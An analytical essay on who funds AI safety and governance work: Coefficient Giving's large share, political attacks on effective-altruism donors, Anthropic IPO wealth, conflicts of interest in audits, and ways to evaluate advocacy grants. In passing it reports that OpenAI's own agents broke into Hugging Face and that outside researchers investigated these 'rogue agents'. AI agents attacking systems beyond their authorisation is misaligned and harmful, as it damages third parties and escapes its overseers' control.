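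The multiple therefore depends on Coefficient's own estimate of how good these groups are. That estimate dates from October 2025, and Good Ventures has since greatly increased its AI giving, which probably makes its marginal grant less valuable and the multiple higher. If more donors support the groups that Good Ventures passes over, the multiple will fall.

Political identity is a separate reason to bring in other donors. Coefficient says that in this field it usually advises donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money, because policy groups benefit from funders who suit the setting they work in. A new German fund may help in Europe. In September, the technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to work that includes international agreements and concentration of power. But if donors only follow Coefficient's recommendations, Coefficient still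 chooses the grantees. A conservative donor can fill gaps in Coefficient's knowledge of conservative groups only by knowing groups that Coefficient doesn't.

### The political attack on the funders

The funders' identity became a national political issue in the United States in the autumn of 2026. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), citing Axios, reports that a memo attacking effective altruism as alarmist, globalist and sectarian circulated in the White House in September. The article names Moskovitz and Tallinn among the movement's patrons. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. In his view, a small group that claims special knowledge of the future wants to restrict everyone else for their own good.

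David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, says that organisations linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Personal ties add to the suspicion. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* reports that he was once the roommate of Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and is now married to Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, though Amodei says he isn't part of the movement.

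A few donors do pay for much of the field, as critics say, but some critics also allege that these donors coordinate its warnings. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an October article in a partisan student newspaper, makes that case about an open letter for a slowdown that 1,300 employees of AI companies signed in July. It connects the two non-profits that helped with the letter to effective altruist funders through grants, past jobs, political donations and accounts on a discussion forum. Those links could explain who had the staff to organise the letter so quickly, but not why 1,300 people signed it. The letter followed OpenAI's disclosure that its own agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, which would have alarmed many people without any help from donors.

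Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that the movement's ideas are strange enough for people to misinterpret them, and that it should explain them better. Others in the movement say it has no leader and that its members disagree. Their reply is a reasonable answer to the charge that the movement is a conspiracy, but it doesn't address the concern about concentrated money, because a movement without a leader can still have one dominant funder.

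Berger told Smith that philanthropy can build expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that people don't necessarily want companies to regulate themselves. He also said that philanthropy has a healthy role in supporting causes that have a strong ethical argument but might never win a majority. That argument works well for research or malaria nets, which don't restrict anyone, but is less convincing for regulation, which binds people who disagree with the donor. Even so, legislators have to vote for an audit law, and its opponents can pay for lobbyists too.

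Coefficient also faces the opposite accusation. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, says Coefficient won't fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Berger denies that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation". Outsiders could test both claims if they knew whom Coefficient turned down and why, but they mostly hear about refusals from applicants who publish them.

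### How much could AI companies' wealth add?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares ended the day 17 per cent higher, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports Forbes estimates of about $20 billion for each of the seven co-founders at the offer price, which is consistent with the $112 billion value given for their pledge of 80 per cent.

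| Source | Approximate value | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion at the offer price | Depends on the share price and on seven people keeping their word |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion, if it receives the planned 5% of shares | Purpose and timing of its grants |
| OpenAI Foundation's stake, roughly a quarter of the company | $220 billion at OpenAI's valuation in the spring of 2026 | OpenAI's shares don't yet trade publicly |
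| Gifts from Anthropic's 5,300 employees | Unknown | Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |

These values can change quickly. In February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, the founders' pledge was worth about $38 billion. At the closing price on the first day of trading, it was worth about $131 billion. So far, the founders have sold just over 23 million shares, for about $2 billion.

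Little of this money has reached AI governance yet. Manifund cites an Inside Philanthropy report that by late September, the OpenAI Foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes, less than a thousandth of the value of its stake. As a rough calculation, if Anthropic's founders gave away a tenth of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, that would provide about $1.1 billion a year, slightly more than Coefficient expects to give this year. Adding this to the 2026 forecasts would cut Coefficient's share from 54 to 34 per cent. But the founders and the OpenAI Foundation would then supply 46 per cent, making the field much more dependent on two AI companies.

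In *The Flood*, Leicht worries about where political money would go, arguing that most of Washington's few advocacy groups share a narrow set of tactics and have strong incentives to protect their position. He also says that conspicuous industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid the subject of AI. If he is right, several donors who each pick the best-known group could do less good than one donor who looked for a new group.

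### Who pays the watchdogs?

Promising to give shares away doesn't remove a donor's financial interest in the company. Suppose an audit law would lower Anthropic's value by 1 per cent. At the offer price, the fifth of the shares that the founders are keeping for themselves would fall in value by about $280 million, and the shares they have pledged to charity would fall by $1.1 billion. A founder who cared only about the charities would still have a reason to oppose the law, unless its benefits seemed to outweigh the charities' loss. Selling the shares before making grants removes most of this conflict, though not a donor's loyalty to colleagues.

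The effect on grants could be subtle and wouldn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Karnofsky has argued for measures that let companies reduce risk without slowing down. Many people with no stake in a company would agree, but the argument also suits Anthropic's shareholders. Transformer expects the shareholders' money to favour alignment research, evaluations and practical governance proposals over groups such as PauseAI, and doubts that groups lobbying for less regulation will get much.

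The conflict of interest is most direct in audits. According to Transformer, Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends outside reviews of developers' safety claims and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, has noted that Anthropic employees could be a major source of donations to the non-profits best placed to do these reviews. METR, which tests advanced models, refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says it is usually stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. In March, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on donations from these companies' employees.

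If an Anthropic employee offered $10 million for the three audit proposals, each would have a different problem. Readers of the university's study would wonder whether it favoured methods that Anthropic's models pass. The university could reduce that doubt by fixing its tests in advance and publishing every result. Opponents of the audit law could say that Anthropic wanted it to burden smaller rivals, and no research protocol could settle that argument. The fellowship would be the safest of the three if the donor had no say in choosing the fellows.

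Similar questions arose this summer when OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research after the attack on Hugging Face. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood's grant came from Coefficient, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. According to the Associated Press, a spokesperson told The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake to an undisclosed non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. Nothing suggests that the stake influenced Redwood's findings. But if that non-profit supports causes the couple favour, those causes still gain when Anthropic does. Coefficient's newer default of giving equity in AI companies to a malaria charity separates the money more clearly, because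 the gains can't return to its AI grants.

TNW also argues that money for auditing AI companies could now shrink along with their share prices, just when audits are most needed. Whether audits would be most needed then depends on why prices fall. After a serious accident, the need for audits would grow as the money shrank. If prices fell because AI proved less powerful than investors had hoped, there might be less need for audits too. A funder can protect itself in both cases by selling some shares early and putting the proceeds in assets unrelated to AI.

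### Which remedies would help?

Adding more advisers would do the most to reduce shared blind spots, provided the advisers are independent. A donor can check this by asking how many of an adviser's recommended groups Coefficient already funds, and whether the adviser investigated the others itself. An adviser whose list nearly matches Coefficient's grantees adds little except staff time, which is also scarce.

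Regranting, in which a donor lets other people give away part of the money, spreads decisions among more people. SFF gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for quick grants, and the combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Each of them can approve a grant alone, so an unusual idea needs only one supporter. But $20 million is about 1 per cent of the field's expected funding for 2026, and donors still choose the regranters. Delegation was also limited in SFF's main round, where the organisation that runs it admitted in September that it had not passed on some of the grants its evaluators recommended.

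Matching attracts new donors, and Coefficient has occasionally offered to match their gifts dollar for dollar. However, matching draws their money towards groups that Coefficient has already chosen, so it does little for work that Coefficient has overlooked. A cap on one funder's share of a group's budget does more to protect the group's independence, but it can also keep the group small. If a group limits Good Ventures to half its budget and can raise only $1 million elsewhere, its budget can't exceed $2 million.

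Public money could support research that neither Coefficient nor AI companies choose. For example, two American agencies, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, are offering universities about $1.5 million per award for a year's work on controlling and understanding AI systems. The university's audit study might qualify. But governments have political interests too, and an American group that relied on federal grants might hesitate to criticise an administration hostile to AI safety advocates. AI companies also back some public programmes, such as Britain's Alignment Project.

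Disclosure is comparatively easy and helps outsiders decide how much to discount a group's claims, but it currently has large gaps. Manifund found that Coefficient's public grants database omitted both a $160 million grant that Coefficient had announced in July and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood. In politics, Anthropic has openly given $20 million to Public First Action, but the group has other donors it doesn't name. Its spokesperson told Transformer that it was representing the public's wish for AI safeguards in an election that opponents of regulation are trying to buy. Transformer replied that this criticism is much weaker while the group's own operations remain opaque.

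Groups that disclose their donors also make themselves easier to investigate. The Stanford Review found some of the links it reported in lists of supporters that one of the non-profits had published, and it would have found less about a group that kept its donors secret. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts the most open groups at a disadvantage, whereas a legal requirement would apply to campaigners on both sides.

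## Do past choices show whether the methods work?

Disclosure would tell outsiders who paid for a grant, but they would still struggle to tell whether it had worked. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 essay by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, compares two American campaigns. Advocates of health care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over several decades, worked out the basics of a plan in advance, and kept talking to groups that could have blocked it. Advocates of a national limit on carbon emissions campaigned for more than a decade, with the support of large companies and an Oscar-winning film. In 2010 Congress passed the health care law, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt suggest that the difference may have been mainly luck.

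Even well-designed campaigns usually fail, so a funder has few successes to learn from. Suppose strong advocacy groups win 10 per cent of their campaigns and ordinary groups win 5 per cent, and a funder thinks a group has a 20 per cent chance of being strong. Winning its next campaign would raise that chance to 33 per cent, and losing would lower it to 19 per cent. Either way, the funder should still think the group is probably ordinary.

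Whether past choices seem to have worked also depends on when the funder evaluates them. Teles and Schmitt point out that America's 1986 tax reform seemed momentous but was gradually undone, whereas airline deregulation lasted. AI policy changes faster. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) called 2024 disappointing because California's governor had vetoed a safety bill and the Senate's AI forums had led to no meaningful legislation. By September 2026, politicians in both parties were proposing AI laws, LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A funder that judged its advocacy grants at the end of 2024 might have ended them too early. But crediting the grants for the new proposals might also be a mistake, because LaCasse links the new concern about AI to recent cyber incidents.

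### Four ways to check a grant

The most direct check is to trace a grant's influence step by step. The Soviet weapons programme described earlier is an unusually well-documented case. Carnegie's president arranged the senators' briefing, Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect", and Ash Carter, one of the report's writers, stayed behind to draft the law with the senators' staff. Open Philanthropy gives a source for each step, though the account of the drafting comes from a book Carter co-wrote. Tracing can show that a grant reached the people who acted, but not what they would have done without it. People also tend to trace the grants that ended well.

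A funder can also compare its forecasts with what happened. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy's staff attach probabilities to outcomes, such as a 70 per cent chance that a grantee will reach a milestone within a year, and later score them. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 70 per cent of those given a 70 per cent chance should come true. But staff usually score their own forecasts, and Open Philanthropy warns that the scored forecasts may not be representative. The forecasts also tend to concern a grantee's output, so they could be accurate even if the grants made no one safer. For example, Prieto's slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), include a forecast of an 80 per cent chance that a research institute would hire at least two postdoctoral researchers.

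Forecasts of the final goal would be more useful but harder to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that forecasts of ten years or more are often too vague to judge. A funder could learn more from short-range forecasts by also predicting what rejected applicants will do. If most of them go ahead anyway, the applicants it funded might have done so without its money too.

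Funders can track interim measures, such as meetings held or bills amended, much sooner than they can count new laws or prevented accidents. The fourth check, independent review, could cover failures and rejected applicants as well as successes, but the reviewer would need access to the funder's files. No such review of Coefficient's governance grants appears to be public.

Coefficient Giving could usefully commission a review now. It shortened its investigations in 2026, and says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. A reviewer could compare grants made before and after the change. If the quicker grants did as well, the longer investigations were probably not worth the extra time, although the comparison would be rough because the mix of grants has also changed.

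### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

Teles and Schmitt want funders to judge organisations by their "strategic capacity" and mostly stop trying to score single campaigns. Strategic capacity is the ability to notice political changes, understand opponents and adapt. Funders can learn little about this from a campaign plan, which covers only what the group will do if events go as expected. Teles and Schmitt recommend that grant officers stay close to the politics, read what their grantees write, and find out which groups others in the field listen to. They would also count it as a success when a group trains young advocates who then move to more prominent organisations.

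They would also judge a funder's portfolio as a whole, over the longest feasible period. This fits the hits-based giving described earlier, and it would keep a sensible grant from being judged a failure because of one unlucky vote.

This advice is harder to follow in AI governance. Teles and Schmitt want a donor to ask whether its portfolio does better than average, but Coefficient supplies more than half the money in AI safety, so the average largely reflects its own grants. A funder that expects transformative AI within a few years also gains little from waiting a long time for results. And in a small field, the grant officer who knows a group well enough to judge it may be a friend of the people who run it. Teles and Schmitt accept that people judge friends too generously and rivals too harshly, but they offer no way to test an evaluator's judgement.

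A more structured method might help with that, such as the framework described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*, which rates a project on nine conditions, including effective champions and favourable timing. If a funder recorded its ratings before a campaign that lost, it could later see whether the cause was bad timing or its own misjudgment of the group. In an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles approved of groups measuring things to improve their own work, but worried that this turns into an audit once donors start looking at the figures.

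### When the numbers rise but nothing is safer

Green-Lowe, the former director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), has suggested several figures that funders could look at, including the first three in this table. The fourth comes from a tracker kept by the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

| Measure | How it could rise without any gain in safety | What to ask instead |
|---|---|---|
| Positive press mentions | AI is in the news more, so every group gets quoted more | Did the coverage explain the group's proposal, and did any official respond? |
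| Endorsements quoted in congressional press releases | An office lists any group that agrees, on a bill nobody expects to pass | Did the office spend time or political capital on the bill afterwards? |
| Edits to bills | The edits are trivial, weaken the bill, or disappear when it fails | Which edits became law, and what would the text have said without them? |
| Members of Congress who discuss AGI or loss of control | Members mention AGI as a reason to race China | How many have supported safeguards at some cost to themselves? |

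Green-Lowe would consider how important each edit was, which helps, but the bill's chance of passing matters too. In an invented example, a group with 20 edits in bills that each have a 1 per cent chance of passing can expect 0.2 edits to become law, while a group with one edit in a bill that has a 40 per cent chance can expect 0.4.

Interim victories can also make the final goal harder to reach. Teles and Schmitt warn that a small law may convince politicians that they have dealt with a problem, exhaust the campaign's supporters, or alert its opponents. Counting meetings and edits is better for detecting inactivity than for showing influence. If a lobbying group has had no meetings and no edits after two years, it probably has little influence. If it has had hundreds of meetings, as CAIP did, the funder still has to find out whether they changed anything.

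Advocates cite the congressional tracker as evidence of progress, so its figures need particular care. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that the tracker grew from a handful of members in early 2023 to 40 in mid-2026. That is slower than the doubling every five and a half months mentioned earlier. If the handful was four members, the number doubled only about once a year. At the faster rate, even a single member in early 2023 would have become nearly 200 by mid-2026. The faster rate may describe a shorter period. A funder should see the underlying data before using either rate.

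A second count shows why the tracker's total is a poor guide to safety. *What Washington Says About AGI* found about 20 members of Congress who take AGI seriously, but at least two of them, the Republicans Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, worried only about losing a race to China. If ten more members adopted that view and voted to speed up AI development, the tracker's total would rise by ten. The second count has weaknesses too, because it relied on one AI model to find members' statements and another to score them.

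The AI Policy Network also tries to change the number it counts. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, a news story on Rep. Min's website, reports that the network's president of government affairs, Mark Beall, told a gathering of lawmakers that America could lose its competitive edge in AI if Congress failed to act on national security concerns. Beall also testified at a House hearing on why American AI "must lead", which thezvi describes in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that a congresswoman cited his testimony there when she asked whether any country, including the United States, could lose control of an AI system. His testimony may well have prompted discussion that would not otherwise have happened. But the hearing was about beating China, and members could have left it wanting either stronger safeguards or a faster race.

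Proposed laws show more commitment than remarks do. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). But a bill still has to pass to become law, and one that attracts only a few committed supporters might make the subject more partisan.

### What Coefficient counts as successes

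Coefficient began supporting AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists did. In 2016 it put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at at least 10 per cent, a view Berger now considers very prescient. This is the best evidence that looking for important, neglected problems can work, because Coefficient picked the subject years before most people saw its importance. The growth of AI confirms that the problem mattered, but doesn't show that the grants reduced it.

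Coefficient Giving lists more specific successes. It funded a Stanford team to create Cybench, which tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks, and supported LAB-Bench, which evaluators use to test for biological risks. Developers and government institutes have adopted such tests, so the grants produced something people wanted. Without the grants, companies would probably have built their own tests, but perhaps later and without a common standard. Showing that the tests improved safety would require a case in which a result delayed a release or led to a new safeguard, and Coefficient doesn't give one.

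The case for Epoch AI, which publishes data on trends in AI, relies on similar evidence. The British government and the 2025 International AI Safety Report have cited its work, and the researcher Yoshua Bengio has praised it. Companies have little reason to publish this data themselves, so without philanthropy much of it might not exist. Coefficient has since renewed its support with $68 million over three years, more than twice what it gave in the previous four. The renewal shows that Coefficient is satisfied, but it isn't independent evidence, because the same funder made both decisions. Good data on AI progress also helps investors and developers, and nobody has compared their benefit with that of policymakers.

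Coefficient points to research on hardware and model security at RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which looked at chips that could enforce rules and at how thieves might steal a model. This was early work on what later became a mainstream security concern. However, Coefficient doesn't name a rule or company practice that changed because of the research.

Coefficient wrote this list to attract other donors, so it had no reason to include failures. Muehlhauser's 2020 post is a fairer starting point, because it lists all 37 grants made up to then that were at least partly for AI governance. Three organisations on it (RAND, CNAS and Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology) also appear among the successes listed in 2025. The others may also have succeeded, since the later list only gives examples. An independent reviewer could find out what became of all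 37 grants and produce the kind of portfolio evaluation that Teles and Schmitt recommend.

### An admitted error and a disputed grant

Berger says that Coefficient expanded its technical safety funding too slowly. It committed roughly $50 million in 2024, after failing to find a senior outside hire to run the programme. Earlier technical grants had also disappointed it, and it was slow to see that AI progress had changed the prospects for such work. The failed search was a staffing problem, but the slow reassessment was a failure of method, because Coefficient relied on an outdated estimate of how tractable the work was. Coefficient was also slow to act on information security. It recognised early that this mattered, but for several years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for it.

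People are usually more believable when they admit mistakes than when they claim successes, but Berger was also explaining why Coefficient planned to spend more. The old rate of spending was a mistake only if spending more would have achieved something, and he acknowledges that the results of the expansion are not yet known. Other funders had covered part of the gap in the meantime, so the delay did less harm than the size of the gap suggests.

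The 2017 grant to OpenAI is harder to judge. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes it as $30 million over three years and the start of a partnership between the two organisations. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, joined the board of OpenAI, which was then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from helping to shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It disclosed Karnofsky's ties to the Amodei family, described earlier, and that Dario Amodei and another OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, were advising Open Philanthropy.

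Some critics objected to the grant at once, so the doubts don't come only from hindsight. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money made little difference to OpenAI, the real benefit to OpenAI was an endorsement.

If OpenAI could easily have raised the $30 million elsewhere, Open Philanthropy deserves neither blame nor credit for the research its grant funded. The grant's value then depends on what the board seat and the endorsement achieved, compared with what $30 million would have done for other groups. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* recalls that OpenAI's Sam Altman offered the seat as a friendly invitation, with no pressure to accept. If so, OpenAI may not have needed the money. Another comment there concedes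 that it is hard to tell what difference any one board member made.

Nobody can tell from public information whether the grant made AI safer or more dangerous. To find out, a reviewer would need the board's records and interviews with people on both sides of its disagreements. Neither OpenAI nor Karnofsky, who now works for its rival Anthropic, is neutral enough to settle the question. But it was a mistake to make such a large grant without stating in advance what would count as success for the board seat.

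### Who can take credit for California's law?

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, named Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project as its sponsors. Berger and Oehlsen include SB 53 in a list of valuable work, but say that Coefficient has funded only some of that work. They don't say whether it paid anyone to work on this bill, so their account doesn't show whether Coefficient's grants contributed to the law.

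Even a complete list of donors wouldn't show who deserves credit. If the bill needed all three sponsors, each could truthfully say that it would have failed without them, and their funders could count the same law three times. If any two would have been enough, removing one sponsor would not have changed the outcome, but removing all three would have. A funder who supported all three could make a stronger claim than one who supported a single group, which is another reason to judge portfolios.

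The law also had earlier causes. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill with whistleblower protections and compulsory risk assessments, but the governor vetoed it. The campaign for that bill may have helped SB 53 pass, but it may also have made passage harder, since Berger thinks the original bill mobilised some influential opponents of AI safety rules. Several companies had also adopted voluntary safety policies already, which made it easier to require published plans. Berger and Oehlsen include work on those policies in the same list, so Coefficient may have contributed to the law through companies as well as advocates.

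A reviewer could learn more by comparing successive drafts with the groups' written proposals and asking the governor's staff why they accepted this bill after rejecting the last one. This might show that a group supplied a particular clause, but not whether the clause prevents harm, which depends on what developers do differently, or whether it will last, since Congress could override it.

### How quickly do priorities go out of date?

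Rethink Priorities surveyed experts on AI governance goals in October and November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The respondents judged what was worth funding just before public and political interest in AI changed abruptly. Some of their answers may still hold, but anyone using the ranking would have to check each one.

Open Philanthropy's priorities from 2020 lasted longer, though by 2024 the doubts about regulation described earlier had eased enough for it to invite detailed policy proposals. Its preference for training people and building institutions has held up better, because researchers can change subjects when the problem changes. This favours general support, which doesn't tie a grantee to the funder's current ranking of problems.

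Opinions about technical work have changed as well. The CeSIA essay quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who thought five years ago that preventing AI systems from pursuing the wrong goals would take profound new insights. He now thinks that about 40 known measures would deal with much of the problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about companies' willingness to adopt them. If he is right, a funder still using a 2021 ranking that favoured basic theory would now be supporting the wrong work.

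Abandoning a priority doesn't show that it was wrong. In 2022, AI safety researchers debated whether more of them should try to buy time, partly through outreach, and the prevailing view was that outreach would backfire because people would do it badly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has since shifted its whole strategy to communications, and CeSIA's head argues that awareness is what the field now lacks. Yet in 2025 Berger wondered whether overreach by safety advocates had contributed to the 2024 backlash, which is roughly what the sceptics had predicted.

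Funders can prepare for such changes by recording the assumption behind each priority and what would overturn it. If Coefficient had written down that it would increase technical funding once researchers could test predicted dangers on real models, it might have noticed sooner that such tests had become possible. Epoch AI's new grant runs for three years, longer than some of these assumptions lasted, so a funder making a grant of that length should check whether its reasons still hold before the grant is up for renewal.
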